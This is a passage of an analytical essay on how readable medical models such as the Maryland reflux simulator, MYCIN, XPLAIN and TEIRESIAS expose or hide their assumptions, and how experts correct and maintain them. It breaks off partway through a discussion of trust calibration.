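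Omissions are hard to find in either the form or a trace, but a knowledgeable reader has a better chance with the form. A gastroenterologist who sees a list of six tracks or three treatments may notice what is missing. A trace from a simulator that leaves out non-acid reflux looks the same as a trace for a patient who doesn't have it. A trace can show that the program applied a value of 160 days, but not which physician proposed it or how confident that physician was.

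### What the team tested

The early trial with 40 medical students does not show whether outsiders can understand the model. In their 2007 paper, McShane and colleagues give only a few lines of observations on how the students managed their patients. They mention no comparison group or test scores, and they planned a more extensive evaluation. The students played the doctor, whereas the form is for the teachers and experts who write cases. The trial also could not have tested a panel on interpreted language, because the team had not yet connected its language software. Users questioned the patient through menus and got prepared answers.

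The 2008 paper on the form supports its case with examples of the form's contents but reports no test with readers. Neither the 2009 overview nor *Explaining Explaining* reports a study that measured what people learned from the form or the panels. The closest evidence is the team's 2009 remark that informal training sessions at the University of Maryland's medical school had shown that the disease models were useful to trainees even without the simulation. The team gave no measurements, so a study is still needed to test this.

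The gap matters more because Nirenburg and colleagues have since suggested, in their 2024 paper, under-the-hood panels as an alternative standard for evaluating AI systems, in a field that relies heavily on benchmarks. That standard can work only if viewers interpret the panels correctly. The group also accepts that adding content to an explanation does not necessarily improve it, which applies equally to a long text in a small scrolling box.

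As a simple first test, researchers could give the reflux form to a group of gastroenterologists and ask whether an untreated patient with a baseline of level 7 will heal if she gives up coffee. In the model she will not, even if she is sensitive to coffee. The answer is in the scrollable text, so the results would show how many physicians had found and understood it.

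## Why a formal model can still hide its assumptions

A gastroenterologist who finds the passage about level 7 and coffee will learn the rule but not the reason for it. Developers of medical software ran into this problem in the 1970s with MYCIN, a program from Stanford University that advised doctors on serious infections. Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules, which it could print in English on request. In theory, students could learn from reading them.

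### What MYCIN's rules left out

A doctor using MYCIN could type "why" instead of answering a question about the patient. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) reproduces a consultation in which the question is whether the patient is a "compromised host", someone with weak defences against infection. The first "why" brings up a rule that a patient who is not a compromised host is not immunosuppressed. The second brings up a rule that a patient who is not immunosuppressed has not received corticosteroids. The third shows that steroids matter because, when a patient has bacterial meningitis and the evidence about its cause is only circumstantial, they point towards *E. coli* and two other bacteria.

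The doctor answers no, and MYCIN concludes that the patient has not had steroids. If the doctor later asks how the program reached that conclusion, it cites the second rule. A doctor who knows that the patient does take steroids can then see exactly where the reasoning went wrong. But however many questions the doctor asks, MYCIN cannot explain that steroids suggest *E. coli* because they weaken the body's control over bacteria that normally live in it. When asked "why", it can only give the rule that needs the doctor's answer and what that rule concludes.

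Clancey found out how much MYCIN's rules omitted when he was building GUIDON, a program that used them to teach medical students. One rule forbids the antibiotic tetracycline for patients under eight but doesn't explain that the drug binds in growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN could work without this explanation because it is the same for every child, but a doctor needs it to judge when to break the rule, for example if no other drug would save a child's life. Clancey's (1993) look back at this work, *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, gives the age limit as seven. The rule alone doesn't show whether the extra year matters, but someone who knows the reason for it can look up when teeth finish developing.

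The people who wrote the rule may not have left these steps out on purpose. When the team asked physicians to justify rules they followed every day, the physicians often could not, or answered slowly and tentatively. The same may be true of some of the Maryland team's figures. If so, a physician asked "why 160 days?" might give a reason that he or she has only just thought of.

Clancey also found assumptions in parts of the rules that looked purely technical. MYCIN tried rules in the order they were entered, so a doctor might get a question about alcohol before one about steroids only because someone had typed in the alcohol rule first. But the order of conditions within a rule often followed a plan, such as establishing that the patient has meningitis before asking what type it is. A student watching the questions could not tell which parts of the order were planned and which were accidental.

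The numbers were misleading too. The steroid rule attaches 0.4 to *E. coli*, which looks like a probability. According to Clancey, such numbers generally mixed how likely a cause was with how important it was to consider when choosing a treatment. A bacterium could therefore get a higher number because it was dangerous to miss.

Some of MYCIN's rules required the patient to be over 17 and an alcoholic. The rule writers assumed that children are not alcoholics and added the age condition to avoid a pointless question, but it looks like a medical criterion. They left out other facts entirely because they found them obvious, such as the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

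As a partial remedy, Clancey wrote a program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by relating each to a general script for infection. In this script, an organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the rule that links alcoholism to one type of bacterium, the program explains that alcoholics have weak defences and may inhale secretions from the mouth and throat, which carry organisms into the lungs. Readers still have to know that the bacterium normally lives in the mouth and throat, and that it can travel in the blood from the lungs to the membranes around the brain.

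Any such explanation has to stop somewhere. The full reason for the tetracycline rule includes the chemistry of how the drug binds, which most doctors do not need. Patil, Szolovits and Schwartz (1981), in *Causal Understanding of Patient Illness in Medical Diagnosis*, dealt with this by storing medical knowledge at five levels of detail in ABEL, a program for disorders of the body's salts and acids. At the top level, diarrhoea causes dehydration. At a lower level, it causes a loss of fluid from the gut, including water, sodium and other substances.

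An explanation can also satisfy people without being true. Medical students learned that low glucose in the fluid around the brain suggests bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Biologists have discredited this account, but Clancey notes that it still helps students remember the rule.

### XPLAIN and the reasons behind a dose

Clancey doubted that writing the missing reasons into the rules would work for diagnosis, because doctors can rarely confirm each step of an infection directly. They usually work out how an organism entered the body after they have identified it. A program that tried to establish every causal step first would diagnose slowly. This is an argument for storing the reasons separately from the rules used for routine diagnosis.

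William Swartout did this at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. Digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but a dose only slightly too high can be poisonous. One danger is that it increases "automaticity", the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. High blood calcium has the same effect, so patients who have it need less of the drug.

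*Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) shows how MIT's older Digitalis Advisor explained its adjustment for high calcium. The program translated its own code into English, so the doctor read that if calcium was above 10, the program set the "factor of reduction" to 0.75 and added high calcium to a list of reasons. The translation matched the code exactly, but much of it described record-keeping, and it never mentioned automaticity.

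Another simple method is to write explanations by hand and attach them to parts of the program. Swartout points out that programmers can then change the code without changing the text, or the reverse. The same could happen with the scrollable boxes on the Maryland form if their text is separate from the values that the simulator runs on.

Swartout's own system, XPLAIN, kept the reasons behind an advice program by writing the program automatically. Swartout (1983) compares an ordinary medical program to a cake made from a recipe, since a cook can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. XPLAIN wrote its program from two stores of knowledge. The "domain model" contained facts, such as the link between high calcium and automaticity, and the "domain principles" contained general methods, such as how to anticipate that a patient will be unusually sensitive to a drug.

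The program writer broke an abstract goal into smaller steps, applying the methods to the facts until it had working code, and recorded how it arrived at each step. When a doctor asked why the program was checking calcium, XPLAIN could look up that step in the record and trace it back to the danger of increased automaticity. Most of the methods for anticipating sensitivity to digitalis would also work for any other drug, so a developer could reuse them with a new set of facts.

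XPLAIN reproduced major parts of the older advisor, and its explanations covered much of what the Maryland form leaves out. But a causal fact can justify lowering a dose without showing how much to lower it. The link between calcium and automaticity does not explain why the factor is 0.75 rather than 0.67, the figure the older advisor used for patients with a severely underactive thyroid. Likewise, a complete causal account of reflux disease would not explain the figure of 160 days.

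The stored facts also reflect people's choices. In 1983, Clancey treated the justification of a rule as an objective record of why the rule was correct. By 1993, he saw it as a "design rationale", an account of why the builders chose this version and what was wrong with the previous one. On this view, anyone studying a disease classification should also ask who made it, where experts disagree about it and when it is misleading.

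In 1979, before building XPLAIN, Swartout asked medical students and junior doctors to try the older advisor and say their questions aloud. Some asked how the program calculated a figure, some asked why it recommended something, and some asked what its words meant. For example, the program asked one user whether the patient's "renal function" was stable. The patient's kidneys were working badly but no worse than before. This counted as stable, but the user wasn't sure. Swartout did not formally analyze these trials, and XPLAIN did not address questions about the meaning of words.

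### One laboratory or two?

Confusion about words is harder to notice when two people each think they understand. Ontological unpacking is a method for finding such cases by restating a data model to make explicit the meanings it had compressed or left implicit. The name comes from languages such as Italian and Spanish, in which the word for "explain" means "unfold".

In *Ontological Unpacking as Explanation*, Guizzardi, Bernasconi and colleagues applied the method to the Viral Conceptual Model, a diagram that Bernasconi and others had designed to organise genetic data on the virus that causes COVID-19. Each box in the diagram stands for something such as a virus sequence or a sample from a patient, and lists the facts to store about it. Programmers could see from the diagram where to put each fact, and several search and visualisation systems already used the model successfully.

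One box had an entry called "Sequencing Lab", for which the designers had combined data from two sources. One source recorded the laboratory that sequenced the virus, and the other recorded the laboratory that submitted the result to a database. These are often different, so anyone who counted sequences by laboratory would have mixed sequencing laboratories with submitting ones.

"Location" was more ambiguous, because it could mean four places. Suppose a man who lives in Milan is swabbed in Madrid, a laboratory in Barcelona sequences the virus, and an institute in Valencia submits the result. Any of the four cities is a reasonable answer to where the sequence comes from. A researcher tracking where a variant is spreading probably wants Milan or Madrid, but a database that gives only "location" might contain Valencia.

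Dates had similar problems. *Semantic interoperability* (Bernasconi, Guizzardi and colleagues, 2022), a longer account of the same work, reports that databases often mix up the collection date with the submission date, which may be months later. Some also fill in a missing month with "January", which makes an incomplete date look precise.

The team redrew the diagram in OntoUML to separate such meanings. OntoUML extends UML, a standard notation for software diagrams, by having the modeller label each box with the sort of thing it represents. Readers need only four of its many labels to follow the example.

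| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | What something fundamentally is, for as long as it exists | A person, a virus, an organisation |
| Role | What something is because of its relation to something else | The host in an infection |
| Phase | A condition that something is in because of its own state, and can leave | Being a puppy, being alive |
| Event | Something that happens, with participants | Taking a swab |

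To apply the labels, the modeller has to ask what a "sequencing lab" is. It is a role that an organisation plays in the event of sequencing, not a kind, because a laboratory that stops sequencing viruses is still a laboratory. Taking the swab, sequencing the virus and submitting the result are separate events, so each needs its own laboratory role, place and date, even if one organisation plays all three roles.

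The events also come in a fixed order. A laboratory needs tissue from a swab for sequencing, and it needs the raw data from sequencing to assemble the virus's genome. A record that puts sequencing before the swab must therefore contain a mistake, and the new diagram gives a programmer a reason to check for it.

The original diagram also blurred the difference between the virus and data about it. Its "sequence" was a database record rather than the molecule inside the virus. Bernasconi and colleagues point out that an unusual letter in such a record may be a real mutation or a measurement error.

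Unpacking cannot resolve ambiguities in old data. If a record gives only "Valencia", the new diagram shows four possible meanings, but someone still has to ask the laboratory which one is correct.

### Do people understand the unpacked version better?

García, Bernasconi and several of the same researchers tested the method on a diagram of metabolic pathways, the linked chemical reactions in human cells. The diagram is part of the Conceptual Schema of the Human Genome, a large model developed in Valencia. *Assessing the value of ontologically unpacking a conceptual model for human genomics* (García, Bernasconi and colleagues, 2023) describes the new diagram and an experiment with it.

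The unpacked diagram contains more information than the original. For example, the team gave every biological event a start and an end, and added phases to show whether a molecule still exists or has broken down. They also clarified the structure of proteins. A protein is a polymer, a chain of smaller units, but the original had unconnected boxes for "protein" and "polymer", so a user could have put the same protein in either.

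The participants were 20 third-year computer engineering students. Such students may later design databases with experts in unfamiliar fields, so they were a reasonable choice for testing whether a diagram can introduce a subject to an outsider. Most had taken classes in UML, but 13 had never heard of OntoUML. Half had taken classes in genomics.

Doctors and geneticists proposed 26 questions about metabolic pathways, and the researchers kept 18, all in true-or-false form. Six were about biological entities such as proteins, six about events, and six about how entities take part in events. The researchers divided them into two sets of nine, with three of each type per set.

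The students first had a 45-minute lesson on each notation and a short test. Each student then answered one set of questions with the original diagram and the other set with the unpacked one. This within-subjects design compares each student's results across the two diagrams, so differences in ability between students matter less. The researchers also varied which diagram came first and which questions went with it. After each set, the students rated the diagram they had just used.

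| Measure (average per student) | Original | Unpacked | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on entities (out of 3) | 1.60 | 2.30 | Yes, unpacked better |
| Correct answers on events (out of 3) | 1.70 | 2.50 | Yes, unpacked better |
| Correct answers on entities in events (out of 3) | 1.55 | 1.70 | No |
| Time on entities | 207 seconds | 248 seconds | Yes, original faster |
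| Time on events | 191 seconds | 251 seconds | Yes, original faster |
| Time on entities in events | 204 seconds | 257 seconds | Yes, original faster |
| Usefulness (8 to 40) | 33.95 | 30.90 | Yes, original better |
| Intention to use (2 to 10) | 8.50 | 6.70 | Yes, original better |
| Ease of use (6 to 30) | not clear | not clear | Yes, original better |

(The averages printed for ease of use are identical to those for intention to use, which is probably a misprint.)

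Students understood entities and events better with the unpacked diagram, and both effects were large. They also took about a quarter longer to answer the nine questions, which the researchers had not expected, and they liked the diagram less. The unpacked diagram's small advantage on questions about how entities take part in events could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.587). With only 20 students, the experiment could reliably detect only large effects, so a modest benefit on those questions remains possible.

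A student who guessed every answer would score 1.5 out of 3 on average. The students did hardly better than that on any type of question with the original diagram, or on questions about entities in events with the unpacked diagram.

Some individual questions were more revealing. Ten students answered each question with each diagram. When asked whether processes are limited in time, nine were right with the unpacked diagram and three with the original. When asked whether events occur in a specific time interval, eight were right with the unpacked diagram and only one with the original, which is far worse than guessing. The original diagram had no times in it, and the students seem to have concluded that biological events have no time limits. If physicians read the Maryland form in the same way, they may take the omission of a treatment or cause to mean that it does not exist.

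The unpacked diagram could mislead people too. Only two students who used it knew that a biological entity can take part in more than one process, compared with eight who used the original. García and colleagues suspect that the added detail confused the students.

The questions about time also make the result harder to interpret, because the unpacked diagram had start and end times and the original did not. Adding those two entries to the original might have produced much of the same gain without any new notation. The researchers say they were not comparing the two notations, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of the labels from that of the extra content.

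*An Initial Empirical Assessment of an Ontological Model of the Human Genome*, an earlier account by García, Bernasconi and colleagues, appears to describe the same experiment, since the scores it gives for single questions are identical. But in that account, students using the original diagram got 68 per cent of the questions on entities right, whereas the published average of 1.60 out of 3 is 53 per cent. The scores for the unpacked diagram agree. The earlier figure would therefore reduce the gain on entities from 23 percentage points to 8. The gain on events is the same in both accounts, so it is the safer result to rely on.

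These results are weak evidence about gastroenterologists, who do not need a diagram to learn that biological processes take time. They need to discover where a model departs from what they know, and the experiment did not test that. The students' lack of practice probably counted against the unpacked diagram. They had known UML for some time but had spent only 45 minutes on OntoUML, so with more training they might have been faster and liked the diagram better.

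### What unpacking costs

Bernasconi and colleagues accept that unpacking takes considerable time and requires ontology specialists to work with scientists, but they think a shared understanding is worth the effort. This is more plausible for a virus database that laboratories around the world contribute to than for a teaching simulator with six diseases.

Readers also have to learn the new notation. A physician who has to learn what a "phase" is before reading a disease model may not bother. The analysts could unpack the model in OntoUML and then give physicians the results in ordinary words, such as "city where the swab was taken". That would keep most of the benefit in the virus example, although the experiment tested only the full diagram.

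A more basic objection is that the labels come from one philosophical scheme, the Unified Foundational Ontology, and philosophers and computer scientists have produced several others. Bernasconi and colleagues chose it partly because it has a well-developed theory of relations, which matter in a subject where every infection needs a host. They describe one of the main alternatives as largely compatible with it. The choice still affects the result, because in this scheme events exist only in the past and cannot change. That suits a swab already taken, but it is awkward for a disease that a patient still has and that a doctor may be able to stop. A modeller could reasonably treat reflux disease either as a lasting condition that goes through phases or as a series of events, but a reader of the finished diagram would see only the option the modeller chose.

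The analysts also have to decide what the original modellers meant. In the original pathway diagram, a link between two events could mean that one came before the other or that the second depended on the first. García and colleagues chose dependence, the stronger meaning, because it was the intended one. They were well placed to know, since some of them had helped build the original. An outsider analysing the Maryland model would have to ask its developers or guess, and the result would look equally precise even if the guess were wrong.

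### Unpacking the GERD level

The Maryland team's GERD level suits this kind of analysis and needs only a few of the labels. The form shows a single number, which is a real pressure for a patient with a weak sphincter but only an equivalent pressure for a patient whose sphincter relaxes too often.

Suppose two simulated patients are both at level 5. The first has a resting pressure of 5 mmHg. The second has a normal pressure of 12 mmHg, but her sphincter relaxes so often that just as much acid gets through. A reader who took the level for a pressure measurement would expect a pressure test to give 5 for both patients, and might think the simulator was broken when the test gave 12 for the second.

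In OntoUML's terms, a sphincter is a kind of thing, and its resting pressure is one of its properties. Each relaxation is an event. Coffee plays the role of a trigger, but only for a patient who is sensitive to it. Inflammation is a phase of the lining of the oesophagus. The GERD level is information that people have constructed about the patient's body, like the sequence record in the virus database, rather than part of the body itself. It combines a measured pressure with an equivalent one under a single name, just as "Sequencing Lab" combined two laboratories.

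An unpacked form might therefore have three fields instead of one: the resting pressure, the frequency and length of the relaxations, and a severity index with a note that the team invented it. Separating the fields would also raise the question of what it means for coffee to lower a sensitive patient by one level. The first patient's pressure could really fall from 5 to 4, or she could only get worse as fast as if it had. A student who measured her pressure before and after she gave up coffee would see a change only in the first case.

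Separating the fields also exposes the assumption that let the team combine them, that only acid exposure matters. A gastroenterologist who has treated both types of patient can say whether that matches her experience. She still could not say why the model subtracts one level for coffee rather than two, because relabelling a number does not explain its size.

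## How readers' objections become corrections

A gastroenterologist who thinks coffee should lower the GERD level by two rather than one needs a way to get the model changed. In their 2008 paper, McShane and colleagues welcome suggestions from outsiders and say the ontology makes changes easy to incorporate. They do not say where to send a suggestion, who decides whether to accept it or how anyone would check the result. The MYCIN project had built a program for part of this process in the 1970s.

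### How an expert could repair MYCIN

*Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes TEIRESIAS, a program that let a medical expert correct MYCIN's rules without a programmer's help. In one example, MYCIN lists *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas* as the likely bacteria in a patient's blood. The expert replies that *Pseudomonas* is wrong and that *Klebsiella* and *Proteus* are missing. TEIRESIAS offers to guide the search for the error and starts with *Pseudomonas*.

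TEIRESIAS displays the rule responsible, which gives weak support to *Pseudomonas* when three laboratory findings fit and the bacterium's family is unknown. The expert accepts the rule but says MYCIN should have worked out the family. TEIRESIAS then shows the two rules that could have done this. One applies only to meningitis in babies up to about two months old and the other only to infections caught in hospital, so neither fits this patient. The expert agrees that both rules are correct, so a rule must be missing.

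The expert types a new rule in English. TEIRESIAS incorrectly parses its two conditions as four, and the expert edits them back to two. The program then displays a message that similar rules usually mention how the organism entered the body, so the expert adds a condition that it entered through the gut. TEIRESIAS prompts the expert for the reason for the change and reruns the same patient's case, and MYCIN's output lists the three bacteria the expert wanted. The new rule fixes all three errors because its conclusion about the bacterial family blocks the *Pseudomonas* rule and triggers another rule that identifies the missing bacteria.

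Davis argues that experts find it easier to explain one specific mistake than to answer a general question such as "What should I know about the patient?" This is plausible, since MYCIN's physicians struggled to justify rules they followed every day.

However, the demonstration was easier than a real dispute because Davis created the error by deleting a working rule, and the stored record lists "Dr. Davis" as the expert who replaced it. The method also assumes that the program reasons soundly and that experts can express what they know as rules. An expert who disagrees with a conclusion but cannot find a faulty rule can only report the disagreement, as a last resort.

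The example suggests six steps between reading a model and repairing it. In the Maryland simulator, each of them could fail.

| Step | What it requires | How it could fail in the Maryland simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Find the assumption | A form or trace that shows it | The default drop in pressure after a mistaken myotomy has no field |
| Dispute it | The original reason and evidence | The form gives no source for the 160 days |
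| Locate it | A link from the result to a value, rule or script | The form does not show the scripts |
| Change it | Permission and technical skill | Case writers can change only the variable values |
| Rerun the model | The disputed case, and cases that should stay the same | The team describes no standard set of test patients |
| Compare the results | A standard for what counts as better | The new result may please the expert but not match real patients |

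TEIRESIAS was weakest at the last step, because it counted a problem as fixed once the expert approved the new answer. Two physicians with opposite views could each have changed the same rule, and both changes would have counted as fixes.

### Changing one number

Suppose a specialist objects that patients on effective medication do not all have exactly one hour of acid exposure a day. The developers could add a cell to the form that permits values from 0.5 to 1.2 hours. The program could then read each patient's value from that cell, with no change to the simulation engine.

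Rerunning the model for a few patients would show that the correction makes almost no difference. In the 2007 paper, McShane and colleagues let healing take up to four weeks if it starts during inflammation and up to eight if it starts during erosion, regardless of acid exposure. A patient with 0.5 hours of acid exposure would heal as fast as one with 1.2. Her acid test would show fewer hours, but her DeMeester score would stay at 10, because the table assigns that score to any exposure up to 1.2 hours.

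Raising the upper limit would matter more. If a weak drug cut a level 1 patient's exposure from 5.28 hours to 1.92, her stages would last 160 days instead of 40, so the drug would slow the disease without healing it. To add such patients, the developers would also have to change the model's structure, because its current rule is that any effective drug starts healing.

### Adding non-acid reflux

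The specialist might object that the model leaves out non-acid reflux, and the team's own papers would support her. Their definition of GERD covers reflux of stomach or duodenal contents, acid or not, and they note that a newer method, impedance testing, can detect the non-acid form. *Inconsistency as a diagnostic tool in a society of intelligent agents* (McShane, Beale and colleagues, 2012) gives the rule of thumb that a model should include anything that tests can measure, that treatment can affect or that changes something else of clinical importance. Non-acid reflux meets the first condition. Its rarity may justify leaving it out of a teaching tool, but it can still be relevant to a patient who has it.

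To locate the omission, she can start with a patient at level 8, who has 1.92 hours of reflux a day. An effective drug lowers her acid exposure to one hour but does not stop the reflux itself:

non-acid reflux = total reflux − acid reflux = 1.92 − 1 = 0.92 hours a day

The model therefore already implies that treated patients have non-acid reflux, but gives it no effect. The specialist has to say what the effect should be. Suppose she says that it causes heartburn in sensitive patients but does not damage the lining, and that some patients should have mostly non-acid reflux before any treatment. The table compares the work this correction takes with the work for the smaller one, whose limit stays at 1.2 hours.

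| Part of the model | Varying acid exposure on medication | Adding non-acid reflux |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | One constant becomes a value for each patient | New values for the acid share of reflux and for sensitivity to the rest |
| Rules | No change | Untreated reflux is no longer all acid; symptoms can arise without damage |
| Tables | No change | Symptoms need a second source; stage lengths stay the same |
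| Tests | The acid test shows a different number of hours | The student can order an impedance test |
| Treatment | No change | A drug can heal the lining and leave the heartburn |
| Form | One new cell | Several new cells and rewritten explanations |
| Tutor | No change | Advice on when to suspect non-acid reflux |

The symptoms would probably take the most work. In the current model, heartburn gets worse as the lining gets thinner, and a single healing script improves both. The developers would have to split that script so that either can improve without the other. They would also have to change the acid test, which reports how closely a patient's symptoms follow the acidity in the oesophagus. By default, the program picks a random value between 0.5 and 0.8, which is too high for someone whose heartburn has little to do with acid.

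Students can currently diagnose reflux disease by checking whether a drug relieves the symptoms. This test would miss many of the new patients, so the tutor would need new advice. The developers might also have to add a treatment, because the 2007 version has no anti-reflux surgery and a student who made the right diagnosis could do little for the patient.

After making the changes, the developers should rerun the model on two groups of patients. A sensitive patient at level 8 who takes an effective drug should now have a healed lining and persistent heartburn. Patients whose untreated reflux is all acid, and who are not sensitive to non-acid reflux, should behave exactly as before. For example, the untreated coffee drinker should still have 0.5 mm of lining on day 240. If she has 0.4 mm, the correction has introduced another error. Even if both groups behave as expected, the developers need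 data from real patients to decide how bad the new heartburn should be.

### What the Maryland team planned

The 2008 paper proposes three ways to revise the models. As researchers discover more causes, the team would replace temporal bridges with causal chains. It could also keep several versions of a disease model, such as a simple one for teaching and a more variable one for research, and it could offer several virtual mentors with different clinical preferences. The team also planned to analyse electronic patient records automatically to check the models and learn more about patients in general. It expected some real patients to fall outside the reflux model's range.

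The group's later descriptions don't clearly show that it completed any of these revisions. In 2012, McShane and colleagues still said the design made bridges easy to replace, but they gave no example. They did let each simulated person have different knowledge, which is the kind of mechanism that several mentors would need. But they described validation as demonstrating feasible "proof-of-concept applications", which can show that a simulator works but not that its patients get worse at a realistic pace.

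McShane, Nirenburg and colleagues (2015) still call the virtual patient a prototype. According to an undated page from UM Ventures, which offers the university's inventions to companies, the working model covers only the oesophagus and needs more development. The team may have made smaller corrections without publishing them, which could explain the achalasia patient's unexpected heartburn after a myotomy. A public version history would show whether the team made such corrections.

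### When experts disagree

Keeping several versions of a model can also record disagreement. This works well for mentors, because two competent doctors may prefer different treatments, but less well for factual questions, such as whether damage to the oesophagus ever heals without medication. Two versions would at least show that experts disagree, but the developers should also say what evidence supports each one and what finding would decide between them. Otherwise, a teacher may choose whichever version makes the better lesson.

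Most medical programs of the period recorded only the outcome of such disagreements. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes a program with profiles of more than 500 diseases. Myers, a prominent clinician, and his medical students developed the profiles over several years from the literature and consultations with experts. Each finding in a profile has a number for how often it occurs in patients with the disease. The paper calls these numbers judgements because the literature seldom contained exact figures.

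In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, jaundice has a frequency of 3, which means that roughly half of patients have it. A 4 would mean that a substantial majority do. If a patient has no jaundice, the program subtracts 7 points from the score for alcoholic hepatitis at frequency 3 and 15 points at frequency 4. If one liver specialist chose 3 and another chose 4, the second penalty would be more than double the first, but the profile records only one number. A reader cannot tell whether everyone agreed on the 3 or Myers overruled someone.

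TEIRESIAS kept a better record, storing each new rule's author, date and reason, and the patient who had prompted it. Davis explains that MYCIN's experts had sometimes been astonished by an old rule, unable to see why anyone had added it. The record identifies whose knowledge a rule contains but has no place to name an expert who objected. Developers could record objections by storing rejected alternatives next to the chosen value, with names and evidence.

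### Readable rules that stopped working

Evidence from a hospital suggests that people who can read a rule may not be able to keep it correct, as the argument so far has assumed they can. Wright, Hickman and colleagues investigated four failures in the alerts that doctors saw at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston (*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, 2016).

One alert concerned amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. It prompted doctors to order a thyroid test if a patient had taken the drug for at least a year and had not had one in the past year. In November 2009, someone changed the record system's internal code for amiodarone from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert. It kept working for patients who already had the old code in their records, and new patients would not have triggered it for a year anyway. The number of alerts then fell slowly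 as new patients replaced old ones.

Nobody noticed the problem until February 2013, when the alert failed to appear while one of the researchers was demonstrating the system. The team fixed it the next day. The researchers estimated from the normal pattern of alerts that 9,774 had failed to appear, though fewer patients were affected because the same alert can appear many times for one person. A physician who read the rule in plain English during that time would have approved it, because the medical reasoning was right and only the code behind the word "amiodarone" was out of date.

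Reading the rule would have helped with another failed alert, which reminded doctors to test two-year-olds for lead. Someone, apparently by accident, added conditions about the child's sex and smoking status without specifying which values should count. Anyone who read the rule should have questioned why a two-year-old's smoking status mattered. With these conditions, the rule could never be true, so doctors did not receive an estimated 176,708 alerts over 850 days.

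The hospital required staff to record every change to a rule and the reason for it, but the log had no entry for this rule since 2006. An automatic log also existed, but a fault made it impossible to reconstruct the sequence of changes, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened. They suspect that an engineer had meant to edit a different rule, in which case any tests would have covered only that one. TEIRESIAS had a similar weakness because it reran only the case of the patient who had exposed the error.

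The other two failures produced too many alerts, and users reported them quickly. After a software upgrade, the system recommended a mammogram for a two-month-old boy. Missing alerts are harder to notice, for the same reason that a missing disease is hard to notice in a simulator. In a survey by the same researchers, 27 of 29 hospital information chiefs had experienced at least one malfunction, and 24 had learned of malfunctions from users. The sample was small and not representative, but *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) later reported similar patterns across organisations and record systems, including trouble with updated codes. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine more cases involving how a patient takes a drug, with both false and missing alerts.

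The researchers could diagnose these failures partly because they had full access to the rules and the source code, so the failures don't count against readable rules themselves. They show that someone also has to monitor the running system. In 2016, Wright and colleagues recommended retesting existing rules after every change, having someone other than the author test each rule, and tracking which rules depend on which codes. The Maryland simulator has fewer outside connections than a hospital system, but its diseases share an ontology with software for processing language. A language researcher who edited a general concept could in principle alter a disease accidentally.

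### The cost of upkeep and current practice

Someone has to fund this work. Building INTERNIST-1's knowledge base took 15 person-years, or about one and a half person-weeks per disease, not counting later revisions. Language models can now draft such material much faster, but someone still has to check it. Keeping several versions of a model adds to the cost, because a correction to one may also be needed in the others.

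Researchers who build models of cells and other biological systems face similar problems. *Making Models That Matter* (Hancock, Anton and colleagues, September 2026) gives them ten recommendations. It cites a 2021 finding that 37 per cent of 455 models in BioModels, a public database, could not be reproduced, even though they used standard formats and curators had worked on them extensively. Publishing a model in a standard format is therefore not enough to let other people check a correction to it.

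One recommendation is modular design, or building a model from parts that developers can change or replace separately. A modular reflux simulator might have one part that calculates hours of acid and non-acid reflux, another that calculates damage, and a third that calculates symptoms. The specialist's correction would still affect all three, but the developers would not first have to separate the calculation of heartburn from that of the lining's thickness.

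Hancock and colleagues also want modellers to justify their design choices, state the limits within which a model is valid and record every change. They want tests to run automatically whenever anyone edits the model or its code. For the Maryland form, this would mean adding the reasons and evidence it lacks, and rerunning it on patients such as the coffee drinker after each edit. They distinguish checking that the code implements the model correctly from checking the model against biological data that its builders did not use. They add that AI-generated code may run without implementing the intended model correctly, so modellers should declare which AI tools they used and at which stages.

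Old versions should stay available because people will keep using them. For example, if a medical school used the reflux simulator in an examination, it needs the version its students saw to review a disputed mark, even if a later version includes non-acid reflux. The paper also encourages people outside the original team to help maintain models, and suggests that databases should support models as they develop instead of only storing the submitted version.

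These recommendations summarise earlier guidance and experience, and the paper does not test whether following them leads to more or better corrections. They also do not cover the special requirements of virtual patients based on sensitive personal data. This omission matters little for invented patients like the coffee drinker, but would matter if the Maryland team checked the models against patient records as planned.

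## What showing assumptions does to trust and to error detection

Careful maintenance protects people who never examine a model themselves. Some of them must still notice when its output is wrong for a particular patient, and developers often argue that showing users how the model works will help.

The argument for showing assumptions depends on four successive steps: users see the assumptions, understand them, judge correctly whether they hold in the case at hand, and then rely on the model more or less accordingly. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, propose a similar sequence as a hypothesis: a good explanation gives users a good mental model of the system, which leads to appropriate trust and better performance. They recommend measuring each stage separately. They define satisfaction as how far users feel they understand a system, and people can feel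 that without understanding it. People can also understand something better but like it less, as the students did with the unpacked genome diagram.

Hoffman and colleagues also distinguish understanding how a system works in general from understanding why it made one decision. The Maryland form supports general understanding. For example, it shows how long each stage lasts for any untreated patient at level 8. Most experiments with clinicians test explanations of single diagnoses, so they provide only indirect evidence about the form.

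### More trust or better trust

*From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) plots how trustworthy users think a system is against how trustworthy it actually is. Trust is calibrated where the two match. Users who overestimate a system's trustworthiness may follow bad advice, and users who underestimate it may ignore good advice.

Suppose a program advises a doctor on whether each of 100 patients has pneumonia, and its advice is correct for 70 of them. Because the question has only two answers, when the doctor rejects the advice, she is right if the advice was wrong and mistaken otherwise.

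| What the doctor sees | Right advice followed (of 70) | Wrong advice followed (of 30) | All advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 50 | 10 | 60 | 50 + 20 = 70 |
| Answers with persuasive explanations | 60 | 25 | 85 | 60 + 5 = 65 |
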